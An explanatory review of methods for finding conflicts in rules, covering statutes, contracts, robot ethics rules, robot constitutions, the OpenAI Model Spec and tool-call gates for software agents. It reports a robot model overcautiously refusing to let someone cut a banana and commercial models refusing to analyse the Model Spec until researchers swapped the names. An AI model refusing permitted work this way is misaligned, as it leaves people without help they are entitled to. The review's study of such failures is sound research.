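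Robaldo and Pozzato also want programs to distinguish conflicts from contradictions. If there is a fire inside a building and a sandstorm outside, one rule may require people to leave and another may require them to stay. Standard deontic logic, the traditional logic of obligation, treats these two duties as contradictory, like a claim that an animal is both a dog and a cat. Classical logic allows any conclusion from a contradiction, so a program that accepted both duties could no longer be trusted on anything else. Several newer logics avoid this by treating the two duties as consistent, but most then can't distinguish a conflict from any other consistent statement. Robaldo and Pozzato's system labels the conflict, so that a program can report it to the legislature and continue reasoning.

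Their system uses RDF, a standard format for publishing data on the web as simple statements about things. They imagine towns publishing a description of every parking meter. When a new law bans cash, a program could download this data and identify the meters where nobody can comply. A system of this kind reasons about the particular people and objects in its data, so if the data contains no drivers or meters, it finds no conflict between the two general rules. Before a law takes effect, some of these people and objects don't exist yet, so a team has to invent them as test cases, and its choices determine which conflicts the program can find. If every invented meter takes cards, the program will miss the conflict between the parking rules.

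The solver in LEGOS-SLEEC generates some of these cases itself, because it can create any events and measurements needed to satisfy the constraints. If it could vary what a meter accepts, it would soon produce a cash-only meter. But it might do so for a country that had already replaced all its cash-only meters, and someone would have to rule that case out. Published data has the opposite weakness, since it covers only the meters that exist today.

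John can obey both rules by parking somewhere else, just as the car in the German highway study could obey its rules by never changing lanes. The conflict is much more serious for a resident with a disability who has to park in Sketty, or for a delivery robot sent to an address there. Robaldo and Pozzato say that conflicts in existing legislation are not so rare and that legislators find them hard to spot by hand. The parking rules are invented, however, so they show how such a conflict could arise but are not evidence that any statute contains one.

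### Conflicts in contracts

Contracts are shorter than most statutes, and the parties can change them without a parliament. *A timed contract calculus* (2017) treats a contract as an object that a program can analyze separately from the systems it will govern, for example to look for potential conflicts or determine which of two contracts is stricter. In *Modelling and Analysis of Normative Documents*, Camilleri and Schneider (2017) use diagrams to represent terms of use, privacy policies and service agreements. These record who must, may or must not do something, by when, and the penalty if they fail. A program can translate the diagrams into timed automata.

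Penalties change what it means to have no way to comply, because a model can treat a breach as another step with its own consequences. Watt, Goodenough and Wong, in *Deontics and Time in Contracts*, encode a loan agreement in L4 as states with steps between them. A borrower who pays on time moves to one state, and a borrower who doesn't moves to another. Legalese's L4 reference page *regulative deontics* offers one answer to what "must" adds if a party can sometimes treat it as "may". A program can check, before anyone signs, that every "must" leads to some eventual penalty if breached.

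Suppose a supplier must deliver by Friday or pay €500, and must not cross a picket line or pay €5,000. If strikers picket the only entrance all week, the supplier cannot comply with both duties. Its cheapest option is to miss the deadline, and a machine could make that choice too. But the choice is only as good as the penalties, which the parties may have set without considering a strike. A low penalty for late delivery may also reflect how hard the damage is to measure, in which case it is weak evidence of which duty mattered more to the parties.

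#### The learned classifier of 2019

Translating a contract into a formal language takes work, so some researchers tried to find conflicts directly in the text. Aires, Granada and colleagues (2019), in *Classifying Norm Conflicts using Learned Semantic Representations*, trained a program to decide whether two clauses conflict. Their data had 11,329 pairs of clauses without a conflict and 228 with one. They took 111 of the conflicts from an earlier dataset. For the rest, a website picked clauses at random from real contracts, and volunteers edited a copy of each to conflict with the original. The researchers assumed that the volunteers had done this correctly and didn't check their edits.

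The method turns each clause into a list of numbers by averaging numbers that represent its words. It joins the lists for a pair of clauses and passes them to a standard classifier, which labels the pair as "no conflict" or one of four types of conflict. On test data it was right 70 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for an earlier neural network. Half of the pairs had no conflict, so always answering "no conflict" would have scored about 50 percent. When the classifier only had to sort known conflicts by type, it was right 77 percent of the time.

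A real contract would be much harder because nearly all of its clause pairs are harmless. A contract with 100 clauses has 4,950 pairs, so a classifier that wrongly flagged only 5 percent of the harmless ones would give the lawyer almost 250 false alarms. The volunteers' conflicts may also be easier to recognise than natural ones, because people who edit a copy of a clause tend to leave most of its wording intact. Since volunteers wrote many of the conflicts, the dataset can't be used to estimate how often conflicts occur in real contracts. Aires and colleagues say they used volunteers because large open collections of real conflicts are hard to find.

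Several of the examples labelled as conflicts also leave a way to comply. In one pair, one clause requires a company called Autotote to provide a working prototype by 1 May 1998, and the other requires it by 12 June 1998. Delivering by 1 May satisfies both. In another pair, one clause allows certain specifications to be amended and the other forbids it, so the parties can obey both by leaving the specifications alone. A third pair does conflict, because one clause makes a packing company bear all the costs of transporting rejected products and the other makes it bear none. A lawyer would want to know about all three pairs, since each suggests a drafting mistake. But the 70 percent measures how well the program recognises inconsistent drafting, which is a broader category than latent conflict.

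Other clashes depend on knowledge that isn't in the clauses. Aires and colleagues cite an example in which a state must replace the rails in an area and must not hamper the transport of goods on the existing line. The clauses mention different actions, so a reader has to know that replacing rails stops trains to see the conflict. The four types of conflict used for training describe how the clauses differ in their parties, actions, conditions and modal verbs, and none is specifically for conflicts that depend on outside knowledge.

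*Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (2025) lists several formal languages that could support such checks, including eFLINT, whose models are executable and can be analyzed to a limited extent, and Stipula, which covers permissions, duties and the exchange of assets. In *Closing the Loop*, a large language model translates legal text into a formal language, and a formal system then works on the result. The paper treats the translation as a random process, so the same clause can produce different encodings. A conflict that appears in only some of them could be a sign that the clause is ambiguous.

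### What courts and officials can resolve

Lawyers can object that a formal conflict often isn't a legal one. Courts generally try to read a statute's provisions as consistent, and they can fall back on the old legal principles for ranking rules. Officials also have discretion. Under section 26D(7), the Singapore Commission may, on an organisation's written application, waive the duty to notify a person, subject to any conditions it thinks fit. The people who run this system expect to deal with unusual cases as they come up. PDPC's *Guide on Managing and Notifying Data Breaches under the PDPA* (2021) says that it doesn't address every scenario, and advises organisations to adapt their response to the incident and seek professional advice where they need it.

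Courts can also interpret rules to excuse someone who had no way to comply. Robaldo and Pozzato argue that John shouldn't be punished whichever rule he breaks in Sketty. If courts agree, the conflict does him no lasting harm, and a legislature with limited time may reasonably leave it alone.

The strength of this objection depends on how the provision is worded. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) observes that the areas of law easiest to formalize use rules rather than standards. "Within 3 calendar days" is a rule, while "in any manner that is reasonable" is a standard. A court can easily decide that sending a letter isn't practicable while the police forbid it, but it has less room to decide that 3 days means 30. The conflicts a checker finds between exact rules are therefore the most likely to remain after a court interprets the text. If the encoder had to invent a figure for a vague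 term, as the German traffic researchers did for dense traffic, a court could dismiss the conflict by rejecting the figure.

Interpretation also takes time. A court usually rules after someone has acted, and the parties may have spent a lot of money by then. If the bank in the earlier example asks the Commission whether it may write to its customers, it may not get an answer within the 5 days. A person in the bank's legal department can call the police and explain the problem, but software that sends breach notices automatically usually can't. An excuse after the fact doesn't help John if his payment app refuses any payment that would break a rule.

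It therefore makes sense to treat a checker's report as a question for a lawyer. If an accepted reading removes the conflict, the encoders should write it into the rules, as they would with the words "subject to" in section 26D. If lawyers disagree, as they might about the bank, the legislature or the regulator can settle the reading in a sentence. Doing this before the law takes effect is much cheaper than waiting for a court case.

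## What checking rules for robots has uncovered

The people who write a robot's rules can usually repair a conflict themselves, whereas changing a statute takes a legislature. Feng and colleagues ran the checker LEGOS-SLEEC on 233 rules for nine systems, which they believed was the largest collection of such rules at the time. They then went through the findings with the team that wrote each rule set, giving it a chance to repair any conflicts.

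### Nine systems and 233 rules

Eight people wrote the rules: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. They worked in teams of two to five, and every team included an engineer or another technical member. Each team drafted its rules, reviewed them by hand and agreed on a final version before the checker ran.

In the table, a gap is a harmful behaviour that the rules permit, and a blocked purpose is something the system is meant to do but cannot do lawfully.

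| System | Stage | Rules | Situational conflicts | Redundancies | Blocked purposes | Gaps | False alarms | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI (care robot) | deployed | 39 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 30.0 |
| ASPEN (finds and treats tree diseases) | design | 15 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 25.3 |
| AutoCar (gives way to emergency vehicles) | design | 19 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 27.7 |
| BSN (body sensors that detect emergencies) | prototype | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 46.0 |
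| DressAssist (dressing robot) | prototype | 31 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20.3 |
| CSI-Cobot (factory robot working beside people) | prototype | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 25.3 |
| DAISY (hospital emergency triage) | prototype | 26 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 30.4 |
| DPA (checks data-processing agreements) | design | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 21.4 |
| SafeSCAD (monitors a driver's attention) | prototype | 28 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 42.4 |
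| Total | | 233 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 38 | 6 | |

The checker found no vacuous conflicts, and all six false alarms were supposed gaps that the teams rejected. The confirmed findings add up to 68, but the paper's abstract gives 62 and its table of repairs covers 63. Kolyakov and colleagues later reported 40 for a set of 233 rules that appears to be the same one. The count of 20 situational conflicts is the same in the text and the results table.

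The number of rules in a set was a poor predictor of how many conflicts it had. ALMI and ASPEN had three conflicts each, although ALMI had more than twice as many rules. SafeSCAD had eight of the 20 conflicts.

In each conflict, only two or three of the system's 20 to 33 measures had to take particular values. This doesn't support Feng and colleagues' conclusion that the rules conflict only in highly limited environments. If the measures are independent yes-or-no questions, one in eight of all possible combinations would still have the required values for three of them. The conflicts may well be rare, but if so, the events and their timing are the more likely reason.

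ALMI is the only system the study lists as deployed, so its three conflicts come closest to faults in a working system. But "deployed" describes the robot. The team wrote these rules for the study, and Feng and colleagues don't report that ALMI ever ran under them.

One published example of a diagnosis involves a deaf patient who falls. One rule requires the robot to keep the patient company after a fall. Another forbids it to do so when it calls support. If the robot calls at the moment of the fall, it must break one of the rules. Neither rule has a time limit, and SLEEC treats a missing limit as zero, so both rules apply only at that instant. Allowing the robot a minute to start keeping the patient company would remove the conflict.

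The teams repaired most of the issues they found. Across all types of issue, they added 52 rules, refined 20, deleted nine, merged six, and defined 15 new events or measures. They classed one SafeSCAD issue as too complex. Most of the added rules probably closed gaps, which made up more than half of the findings. Feng and colleagues describe merging and refining rules to resolve conflicts, but they do not trace any individual repair.

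The study is good evidence that careful people write conflicting rules. Each conflict comes with a concrete situation and a proof that every way of continuing from it breaks a rule, and the proof doesn't depend on who wrote the rules. The evidence that the tool helped people is weaker. The rule authors were co-authors of the paper, although Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the tool's developers. The study had no control group, so we can't tell how many conflicts the same people would have found by spending more time reading the rules. It also had no independent list of the true conflicts, so Feng and colleagues couldn't measure how many the checker missed.

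### Conflicts that depend on what the words mean

A follow-up on the same nine rule sets found some conflicts that the first check had missed. Like the basic check that found no link between "evacuate" and "fly", LEGOS-SLEEC treats event names as unrelated labels. It therefore reports no conflict when one rule requires a device to mute its notifications on a low battery and another requires it to send the user a warning.

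Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, used a language model to propose the missing connections, such as that two events can't happen together or that one must come before the other. The model had to write a justification before each verdict. A program then removed claims that contradicted one another. If the output included both the claim that closing a door always involves locking it and the claim that closing comes before locking, the program dropped the first.

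An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist judged the remaining proposals. A majority accepted 53 of 103 overall, but only six of 25 for AutoCar. Human review was essential because a false connection can make the checker report a conflict that doesn't exist.

With the accepted connections added, the checker found seven more redundancies and six vacuous conflicts, five of them in DAISY's rules. Manual review had missed these six, although the first study had suggested that careful review explained the absence of vacuous conflicts. The earlier proofs were still correct for the rules as encoded, which didn't include the connections. The first check had found 20 of the 26 conflicts now known from both studies. There may be more, since the model proposed no connections for DressAssist, which has the largest vocabulary of the nine.

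One DAISY rule requires the robot to examine a patient's state when it meets the patient. The rule sets no time limit, so the examination must happen at the instant of the meeting. If the two can't happen together, the robot can never meet a patient without breaking the rule. The paper suggests allowing 10 minutes for the examination. The fault is in the encoding, since no nurse would read the original instruction as requiring both at once.

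The study also compared ways of writing rules:

- A philosopher and a psychologist wrote 19 rules for Tabiat, an app for people with chronic lung disease, without guidance. The rules had no conflicts.
- A lawyer and a doctor followed a systematic procedure for Casper, a robot for people with dementia, and checked their work by hand. They wrote 57 rules with 24 conflicts.
- The groups then swapped systems and used both the procedure and the checker. They finished with 26 rules for Casper and 28 for Tabiat, all free of conflicts, but needed at least twice as long as the systematic procedure alone had taken.

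The second result isn't surprising, because a list of 57 rules has 1,596 pairs that could clash, while a list of 19 has 171. The shorter list also covered fewer of its system's abilities. With four people and two different systems, the experiment can't separate the effect of the method from the effects of the people and the task.

In this work the language model supplied background knowledge, and people made all the repairs. Feng and colleagues left automatic repair suggestions to future work, and in 2025 Kolyakov and colleagues still listed them as a next step. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, also from 2025, brings a language model closer to the repair step. In its experiment, experts in law, ethics and psychology worked on rule sets with planted conflicts and had 25 minutes for each task. The researchers measured how long the experts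 took and how often they had to resubmit the rules. Planting the conflicts meant the right answers were known, unlike in the nine case studies, but planted conflicts may be easier to repair than natural ones.

### Withdrawn consent and outdoor monitoring

The 2024 studies found no conflicts in the rules for BSN, the network of body sensors, but *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports one in a new set of rules for the same system. The earlier rules expressed social, legal and ethical norms. The new set also covers what the system is built to do and how it should adapt, so the checker can find conflicts between a norm and a function.

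The team starts from stakeholders' values, such as autonomy and privacy, and turns them into goals alongside the system's ordinary goals. It then breaks the goals down into tasks. For each task, a program generates rules that say when to start it, how soon it must be under way, how to record success or failure, and which events must prevent it. Two of the generated rules conflict:

- When the system starts the task of tracking vital signs outdoors, tracking must be under way within 300 seconds.
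- When the system has applied a patient's switch to partial tracking, it must not track vital signs outdoors.

The team describes a clash that arises when a patient limits consent during outdoor monitoring, but the printed rules conflict in far fewer cases. The ban has no time limit, so under SLEEC's convention it lasts for a single instant. If the task starts at second 0 and the patient limits consent at second 100, the rules allow the system to begin tracking at second 101. The two rules clash only if the patient limits consent at exactly second 300, the deadline for tracking to begin, and tracking hasn't started yet. A 300-second ban would come closer to what the team describes, because a ban starting at second 100 would last until second 400 and cover the rest of the time allowed for tracking to begin.

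Two requirements experts and the system's engineer met to resolve the conflict. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would compromise the system, so they ruled that out. They considered hiding the patient's identity, changing how the sensors transmit data, and continuing to collect data without using it. They chose the first two, removed the ban on outdoor tracking and generated a new set of rules. The team doesn't report running the checker on the new set.

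No patient, lawyer or ethicist took part in the session, although the team says that resolving the conflict requires non-technical stakeholders. The team separates "hard" ethical constraints, such as safety, from "soft" values, such as autonomy and privacy, which it considers open to compromise. But its description of the consent goal cites health and data-protection regulations as sources. If the law requires the system to stop, three engineers can't waive that requirement, and the engineer's constraint would be a reason to redesign the sensors.

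### Rules that end up too weak or too strict

Deleting one of two clashing rules removes the conflict, but it also removes any protection the deleted rule provided. The insufficiency check looks for such gaps. Someone describes a harmful behaviour, called a concern, and the solver searches for a history that contains it and breaks no rule. If it finds one, the rules are too weak to prevent the harm.

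For BSN, the concern could be that the system tracks a patient outdoors after the patient limits consent. With the ban removed, the solver would probably immediately find a history in which this happens, unless another rule prevented it. The stakeholders would then have to decide whether anonymous tracking is still harmful. If they thought it acceptable, they could narrow the concern to data that identify the patient.

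The opposite repair would keep the ban and stop all outdoor tracking. This could make the rules over-restrictive, meaning that no lawful history achieves at least one of the system's purposes. To check for this, stakeholders describe a purpose, such as detecting an emergency outdoors, and the solver looks for a lawful history that includes it. Anonymising the data could cause a similar problem, because responders need to know which patient is in danger. The 2026 tool can generate purposes from the system's goals, so designers don't have to remember to write each one.

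Feng and colleagues give an example of over-restrictive rules, in which a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. The robot must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall. If one of its purposes is to stay for at least 30 minutes after a fall, it cannot achieve that purpose without breaking a rule.

However, the check for strictness is lenient, because rules pass if even one lawful history achieves the purpose. Suppose the designers let the robot stay for 21 minutes after the call. The rules then pass because a robot that delays the call until minute 10 may stay until minute 31, even though a robot that calls immediately still has to leave by minute 21. The check for weakness is much more demanding, since rules fail if even one lawful history contains the harm.

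This difference may partly explain why the nine case studies produced 38 gaps and only two blocked purposes, both in SafeSCAD. It may also explain why all the false alarms were reported as gaps. The teams traced these to overly broad descriptions of concerns. Some findings raised questions that took real discussion, such as whether it is bad to let patients disconnect the sensors that track their health.

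Both checks depend on what people think to write down, and both work properly only after the conflicts are gone. If a vacuous conflict keeps smoke alarms out of every lawful history, for example, the solver can't find any harm that follows an alarm, and the rules look safer than they are. In their follow-up, Feng and colleagues therefore resolve conflicts first, then check for weakness and strictness, and deal with redundant rules last. They rerun the checks after any repair.

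### Constitutions that a model writes

In these studies, people wrote the rules or approved the goals behind them, and a checker then examined an encoding of the rules. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a different approach, in which a model writes the rules and they stay in English. The set of rules, called a constitution, goes into the prompt of the model that controls or supervises the robot.

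The process starts with an ordinary image of a home or office. A model suggests a dangerous change, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator adds it. The model then invents situations and instructions for the scene, along with rules that would prevent harm. One rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.

A merging step combines these rules into a constitution. It adds a rule only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and the rule introduces no "ethical conflicts". This may remove some obvious clashes, but it doesn't systematically search for situations where every available action breaks a rule. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that their constitutions may contain conflicts and leave detecting and resolving them to future work.

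One of the printed constitutions contains a possible conflict similar to ALMI's. It requires the robot to obtain consent before any action, and to activate emergency systems without hesitation when a situation becomes unsafe. If a room fills with smoke and the only person there refuses help, the robot can't follow both rules literally. Another rule prioritises human safety and well-being, which probably favours activating the emergency systems, but respecting a person's refusal is arguably part of their well-being too.

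Sermanet and colleagues evaluate constitutions by comparing a model's judgments of whether instructions violate the constitution with people's judgments of whether those instructions are undesirable. With the best constitution, the model's judgments matched people's 84.3 percent of the time, averaged over normal use and a test in which the model was prompted to reverse good and bad. In normal use, they matched 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 83.6 percent without a constitution.

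A high score doesn't rule out latent conflicts. Suppose a scene has two possible instructions, people approve of one, and the constitution forbids both. The model gets one answer right and one wrong, the same score it would get for an ordinary mistake, so the score doesn't show that the robot had no permitted option.

A model also amends the constitutions. For each rule, it generates a case where following the rule would go wrong, adds an exception or qualification, and repeats. Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human, could prevent a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended version requires it to minimise harm. This helps with rules that are too strict, but the model amends one rule at a time, and fixing one can create a clash with another.

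Sermanet and colleagues advise people to review a constitution carefully before using it, and they don't intend theirs for uses that need safety guarantees. Their best-scoring constitution would be hard to review because it has 128 rules averaging about 2,300 characters each. Checking every pair of rules for conflicts would take 8,128 comparisons, and checking for conflicts among three rules would add more.

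In a live test, the model refused to allow someone to cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that interpreting a constitution requires common sense. Common sense might also let a robot act when two rules conflict. But the model would then choose which rule to break, and the people who reviewed the constitution might not know about the conflict.

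## Controlled comparisons on policies for language models and software agents

Sermanet and colleagues left the search for conflicts in their robot constitutions to future work. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) searched a similar document, the OpenAI Model Spec, which sets out in English how OpenAI's language models should behave. They built a checker called VeriSpec and compared it with five simpler methods on the same text. The case studies of robot rules had no such comparison, so they could not show which parts of a checker matter.

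### Checking rules that stay in English

The Model Spec is hard to translate into a formal language because much of its meaning depends on worked examples and on words such as "should" and "typically". VeriSpec therefore leaves the rules in English and uses a language model as the checker.

VeriSpec starts by turning the document into a list of rules. The published text already had labels on 279 statements, and Xie and colleagues added 126 with the help of a coding agent, for a total of 405. Each entry lists when the rule applies, what it requires, its authority level, and the examples and exceptions elsewhere in the document that affect its meaning. There are five authority levels, and higher-level rules override lower-level ones. VeriSpec compares only rules on the same level, where the ranking can't resolve a conflict.

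A list of 405 rules has 81,810 pairs, most of them about unrelated behaviour. To avoid checking them all, VeriSpec sorts the rules into 45 topics, such as output format and flattery, and merges small sets of related rules until it has 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then examines each group five times. Commercial models often refused to analyze the document in depth, so Xie and colleagues first replaced the names of OpenAI and its models with invented ones.

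To report a conflict, the model has to describe a concrete situation in which both rules apply, and argue that no response could satisfy both and that nothing in the surrounding text resolves the clash. This is weaker evidence than LEGOS-SLEEC produces for robot rules, because people still have to check the model's written argument, whereas LEGOS-SLEEC uses a solver to prove that every continuation of the situation breaks a rule. *MANTRA* (2026), a method for building tests of software agents, is closer to LEGOS-SLEEC because it also uses a solver. When its generated compliance checks disagree with its description of what the agent's tools do, the solver returns a short sequence of actions that demonstrates the disagreement.

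### Code that must stay unchanged and must run

Suppose a user pastes in a program with a missing bracket, asks the assistant to add explanatory comments, and wants only the code back. Two rules on the same authority level apply:

- When the assistant transforms a text, it should not change anything that the user didn't ask it to change.
- Code meant for use should typically run without syntax errors.

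The code won't run unless the assistant adds the missing bracket, a change the user didn't ask for. The assistant also can't explain the problem alongside the code, because the Model Spec rules out remarks when the user wants only the output. Mentioning the bracket in one of the comments the user requested may be the most helpful response, but the program still wouldn't run.

Two reviewers accepted this as a real conflict because the Model Spec doesn't say which rule takes precedence. OpenAI could reply that "typically" allows an exception, or that the rule about running code covers only programs the assistant writes itself. Both readings are plausible, and OpenAI could settle the matter by adding a sentence to the Model Spec.

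### Five baselines and five confirmed conflicts

The 160 requests to the model produced 17 reports, which Xie and colleagues reduced to 13 by merging duplicates. The two reviewers judged each report separately, discussed disagreements and confirmed five. All five baselines used the same model and also had five attempts each.

| Method | Reported | Confirmed | Share confirmed | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
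| Coding agent with the whole document | 9 | 0 | 0% | $27.66 |
| One prompt with the whole document | 16 | 0 | 0% | $4.92 |
| Text of each section, witness required | 10 | 1 | 10% | $58.64 |
| Rules grouped by section, witness required | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | $63.94 |
| Rules grouped by topic, no witness required | 221 | 3 | 1.4% | $47.46 |
| VeriSpec (rules grouped by topic, witness required) | 13 | 5 | 38.5% | $55.62 |

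The methods in the last two rows used the same groups of rules, so comparing them isolates the effect of requiring a witness and its two accompanying arguments. Without this requirement, the model reported 218 conflicts that the reviewers rejected, compared with eight for VeriSpec. In most of the rejected reports, an exception, an example or the ranking of levels resolved the clash, or a single response could satisfy both rules. The running costs exclude the reviewers' time. At ten minutes per report, one person would need nearly 37 hours to review 221 reports and just over two hours to review 13.

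Grouping by topic also seems to help. The two methods that kept to the document's own sections confirmed only one conflict, between rules in the same section, and missed the one about code, whose rules are in different sections. But these numbers are small and come from a single document. The difference between five confirmed conflicts and three could easily be due to chance, though the drop in false alarms is far too large for that.

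The other four confirmed conflicts concern these situations:

- A local law requires the assistant to leave something out and forbids it to say so. One rule requires it to follow the law, and another requires it to tell the user about legal omissions.
- A user asks for a fictional speech in favour of slavery. One rule requires a clear statement that such violations of human rights are wrong, while another says to help with creative work without imposing a point of view.
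- A developer wants a bare translation of the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" for automatic processing. The assistant should add no comment, but it should also point out false premises.
- A parent describes putting a child at risk and asks for reassurance. One rule permits polite reassurance, and another forbids flattery.

In the last case the assistant can comply with both rules by withholding the reassurance. The wording may still deserve a correction, but only four of the 13 reports (31 percent) describe latent conflicts in the strict sense. The legal case arises only where such a law exists, so it depends on a fact outside the document, like the cash-only parking meter in Sketty. OpenAI's developers responded positively to the five reports and began internal discussions, but this does not confirm each conflict.

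### Conflicts that a language model misses

The 38.5 percent measures precision, the share of reports that are right. Nobody knows VeriSpec's recall, the share of all real conflicts that it found, because nobody has a complete list of conflicts in the Model Spec.

VeriSpec probably misses some conflicts. A group of 26 rules has 325 pairs, so 32 groups can cover at most 10,400. The five levels together contain 27,589 same-level pairs, so over 60 percent of them never reached the model in the same request. Most of those pairs are surely harmless, but the grouping relies on topics that a model proposed, so it could separate two rules that conflict. VeriSpec also defines a conflict as a clash between two rules, so it isn't designed to report conflicts that require three.

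Xie and colleagues say that when the search is repeated, the number of distinct reports levels off at the fifth attempt. But they made only five attempts, and it would take a sixth to show whether new reports had stopped coming. They also do not say whether the three conflicts confirmed without a witness requirement are among VeriSpec's five. Any that are not would be conflicts that VeriSpec is known to have missed.

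In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions in the privacy policies of ten popular apps. PolicyLint, an older tool that works from language patterns, reported five, all false. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each run with a short prompt and a detailed one, together found 18 real contradictions. Fifteen of the 18 appeared under only one of the four combinations of model and prompt.

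When most of the contradictions found were found only once, many others have probably been missed. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species their traps have missed. If exactly two combinations found each of the other three contradictions, one of the ecologists' standard formulas gives 18 + ¾ × 15² ÷ (2 × 3), or about 46 contradictions in total. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes independent searches, and the two models probably miss some of the same contradictions.

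Aryal and colleagues also found that a precise definition of a contradiction reduced false alarms. The share of GPT-5.2's reports that were right rose from 9.1 percent with the short prompt to 26.3 percent with the definition in the prompt. One false alarm under the short prompt involved two statements in WhatsApp's policy that can both be true: an Irish company is the service provider, and an American one is the contact for privacy questions.

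Researchers can also observe how language models behave under the rules. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 410,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving honest business advice. Three judge models decided whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. All five models failed to comply on 1.1 percent of a random sample of 1,000 requests, and on 5.1 percent of the requests on which they disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues take these shared failures as a sign of faults in the Model Spec, and they found contradictory principles when they read such cases.

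Xie and colleagues point out that the signal is indirect. Models may disagree because their makers trained them differently, and a conflict that every model resolves the same way produces no disagreement. Five bad responses also don't prove that no good response exists. The judges agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the method generates many concrete requests that a checker could use as candidate witnesses.

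### A rule that blocks its own condition

Software agents act through tools, which are functions for tasks such as looking up an order or changing a booking. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a company's written policy into a gate, a program that allows or blocks each tool call. A language model proposes the rules, and ordinary code checks and enforces them. For example, the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the flight-change tool for basic economy reservations.

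The retail policy in their tests, which comes from a public benchmark, tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation, by finding the customer's ID from an email address or from a name and zip code. The language model turned this into a rule that blocks every tool until the customer has been authenticated. A conversation under that rule would run as follows:

1. The customer gives an email address, and the agent calls the tool that looks up the ID.
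2. The gate blocks the call, because the agent has not authenticated the customer yet.
3. The agent tries the lookup by name and zip code, and the gate blocks that too.

No other tool can authenticate anyone, so the agent can never use any tool. The written policy is sound, but its encoding creates a conflict by blocking both ways of doing what the policy requires.

NOMOS finds this fault without a solver. For each condition, a person lists the tools that can make it true. If a rule blocks one of those tools until the condition is true, the compiler removes that tool from the rule. Similar comparisons of lists catch other faults. In the airline policy, the model proposed an authentication rule although the airline has no authentication tool, so nothing could lift the block. The model also applied a customer confirmation rule to tools that only look things up, so the agent would have had to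 ask permission before checking a flight's status.

Such faults affected 29 of 79 proposed rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the retailer. A larger commercial model also introduced some of them when it compiled the airline policy, so the check is still needed with a stronger translator.

To measure what each check contributes, Yu and colleagues froze one set of proposals for each policy and switched the checks off. They then counted the rules that could never work as intended:

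| Checks in use | Airline rules kept | Of these, unable to function | Retail rules kept | Of these, unable to function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| All but the check for self-blocking rules | 8 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| All but the check that a tool supplies the data a rule reads | 10 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| All but the check that some tool can meet the condition | 9 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| None | 14 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

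#### Effects on completed tasks

This experiment counts broken rules, not failed tasks. Yu and colleagues conclude that the authentication rule would make every retail conversation fail. The rule's logic does imply this for any task that needs a tool, but they don't report running the airline or retail agent under unchecked rules.

They compared agents under the checked rules with agents under no gate, using simulated customers from the same benchmark. With the gate, success on a single attempt rose from 39.2 to 47.6 percent for the airline and fell from 52.4 to 50.2 percent for the retailer, though either change could be due to chance. The airline agent did become more reliable, since the estimated share of tasks it would complete three times in a row rose from 23 to 37 percent. These results show that a checked gate need not make agents worse at their tasks, but they don't measure the effect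 of removing the check.

A third set of tasks, in a workplace chat system, does include a live run with one check missing. A rule against contacting unknown recipients relied on a "recipient" value that some of the tools it covered don't have, so it never blocked those tools. With this fault, the agent completed 57.1 percent of ordinary tasks. After the check replaced the faulty rule with a broader one that worked, the agent completed 14.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent without any gate.

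Removing a static check can therefore reduce or increase the number of completed tasks, depending on whether the broken rule blocks everything or nothing. The repaired chat rule did what its text said and let the agent contact only people and channels that the user had named. But ordinary chat work often involves a channel or link that the agent finds by reading messages, so the rule was over-restrictive, like those that left robots unable to achieve their purposes. A check of the rule's structure can't detect this problem.

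#### Two rules that block each other

NOMOS checks each rule separately for self-blocking, so it misses pairs of rules that block each other. Suppose one rule blocks the order lookup until the agent has verified the customer, and another blocks verification until the agent has looked up an order. Neither rule blocks its own condition, so both pass, but the agent can't take either step. Yu and colleagues wrote a pair of rules with this fault in the compiler's vocabulary, and the gate loaded them without flagging them.

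A simple extension would catch many such cases. A program could begin with the tools that no rule blocks, add every tool that those can unlock, and repeat until nothing changes. Any tool not added by then can never be unlocked. This works as long as no action locks a tool again. Some of the NOMOS rules do lock tools again, because a customer's confirmation is valid for only one change.

Yu and colleagues work for the company that built NOMOS. Their paper prints every rule that the gate enforced, so outsiders can inspect the results. Outsiders can't rerun the compiler, because Yu and colleagues have not released the NOMOS code.

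### Proof of conflict without proof of consistency

Network operators write policies about which locations may reach which parts of a network. *Can You Check That?* (Masood and Nofal, 2026) tested a conflict check on 500 sets of such requirements from NetConfEval, a public benchmark. One set both forbids Geneva from reaching the address block 100.0.4.0/24 and requires that the block be accessible from Geneva.

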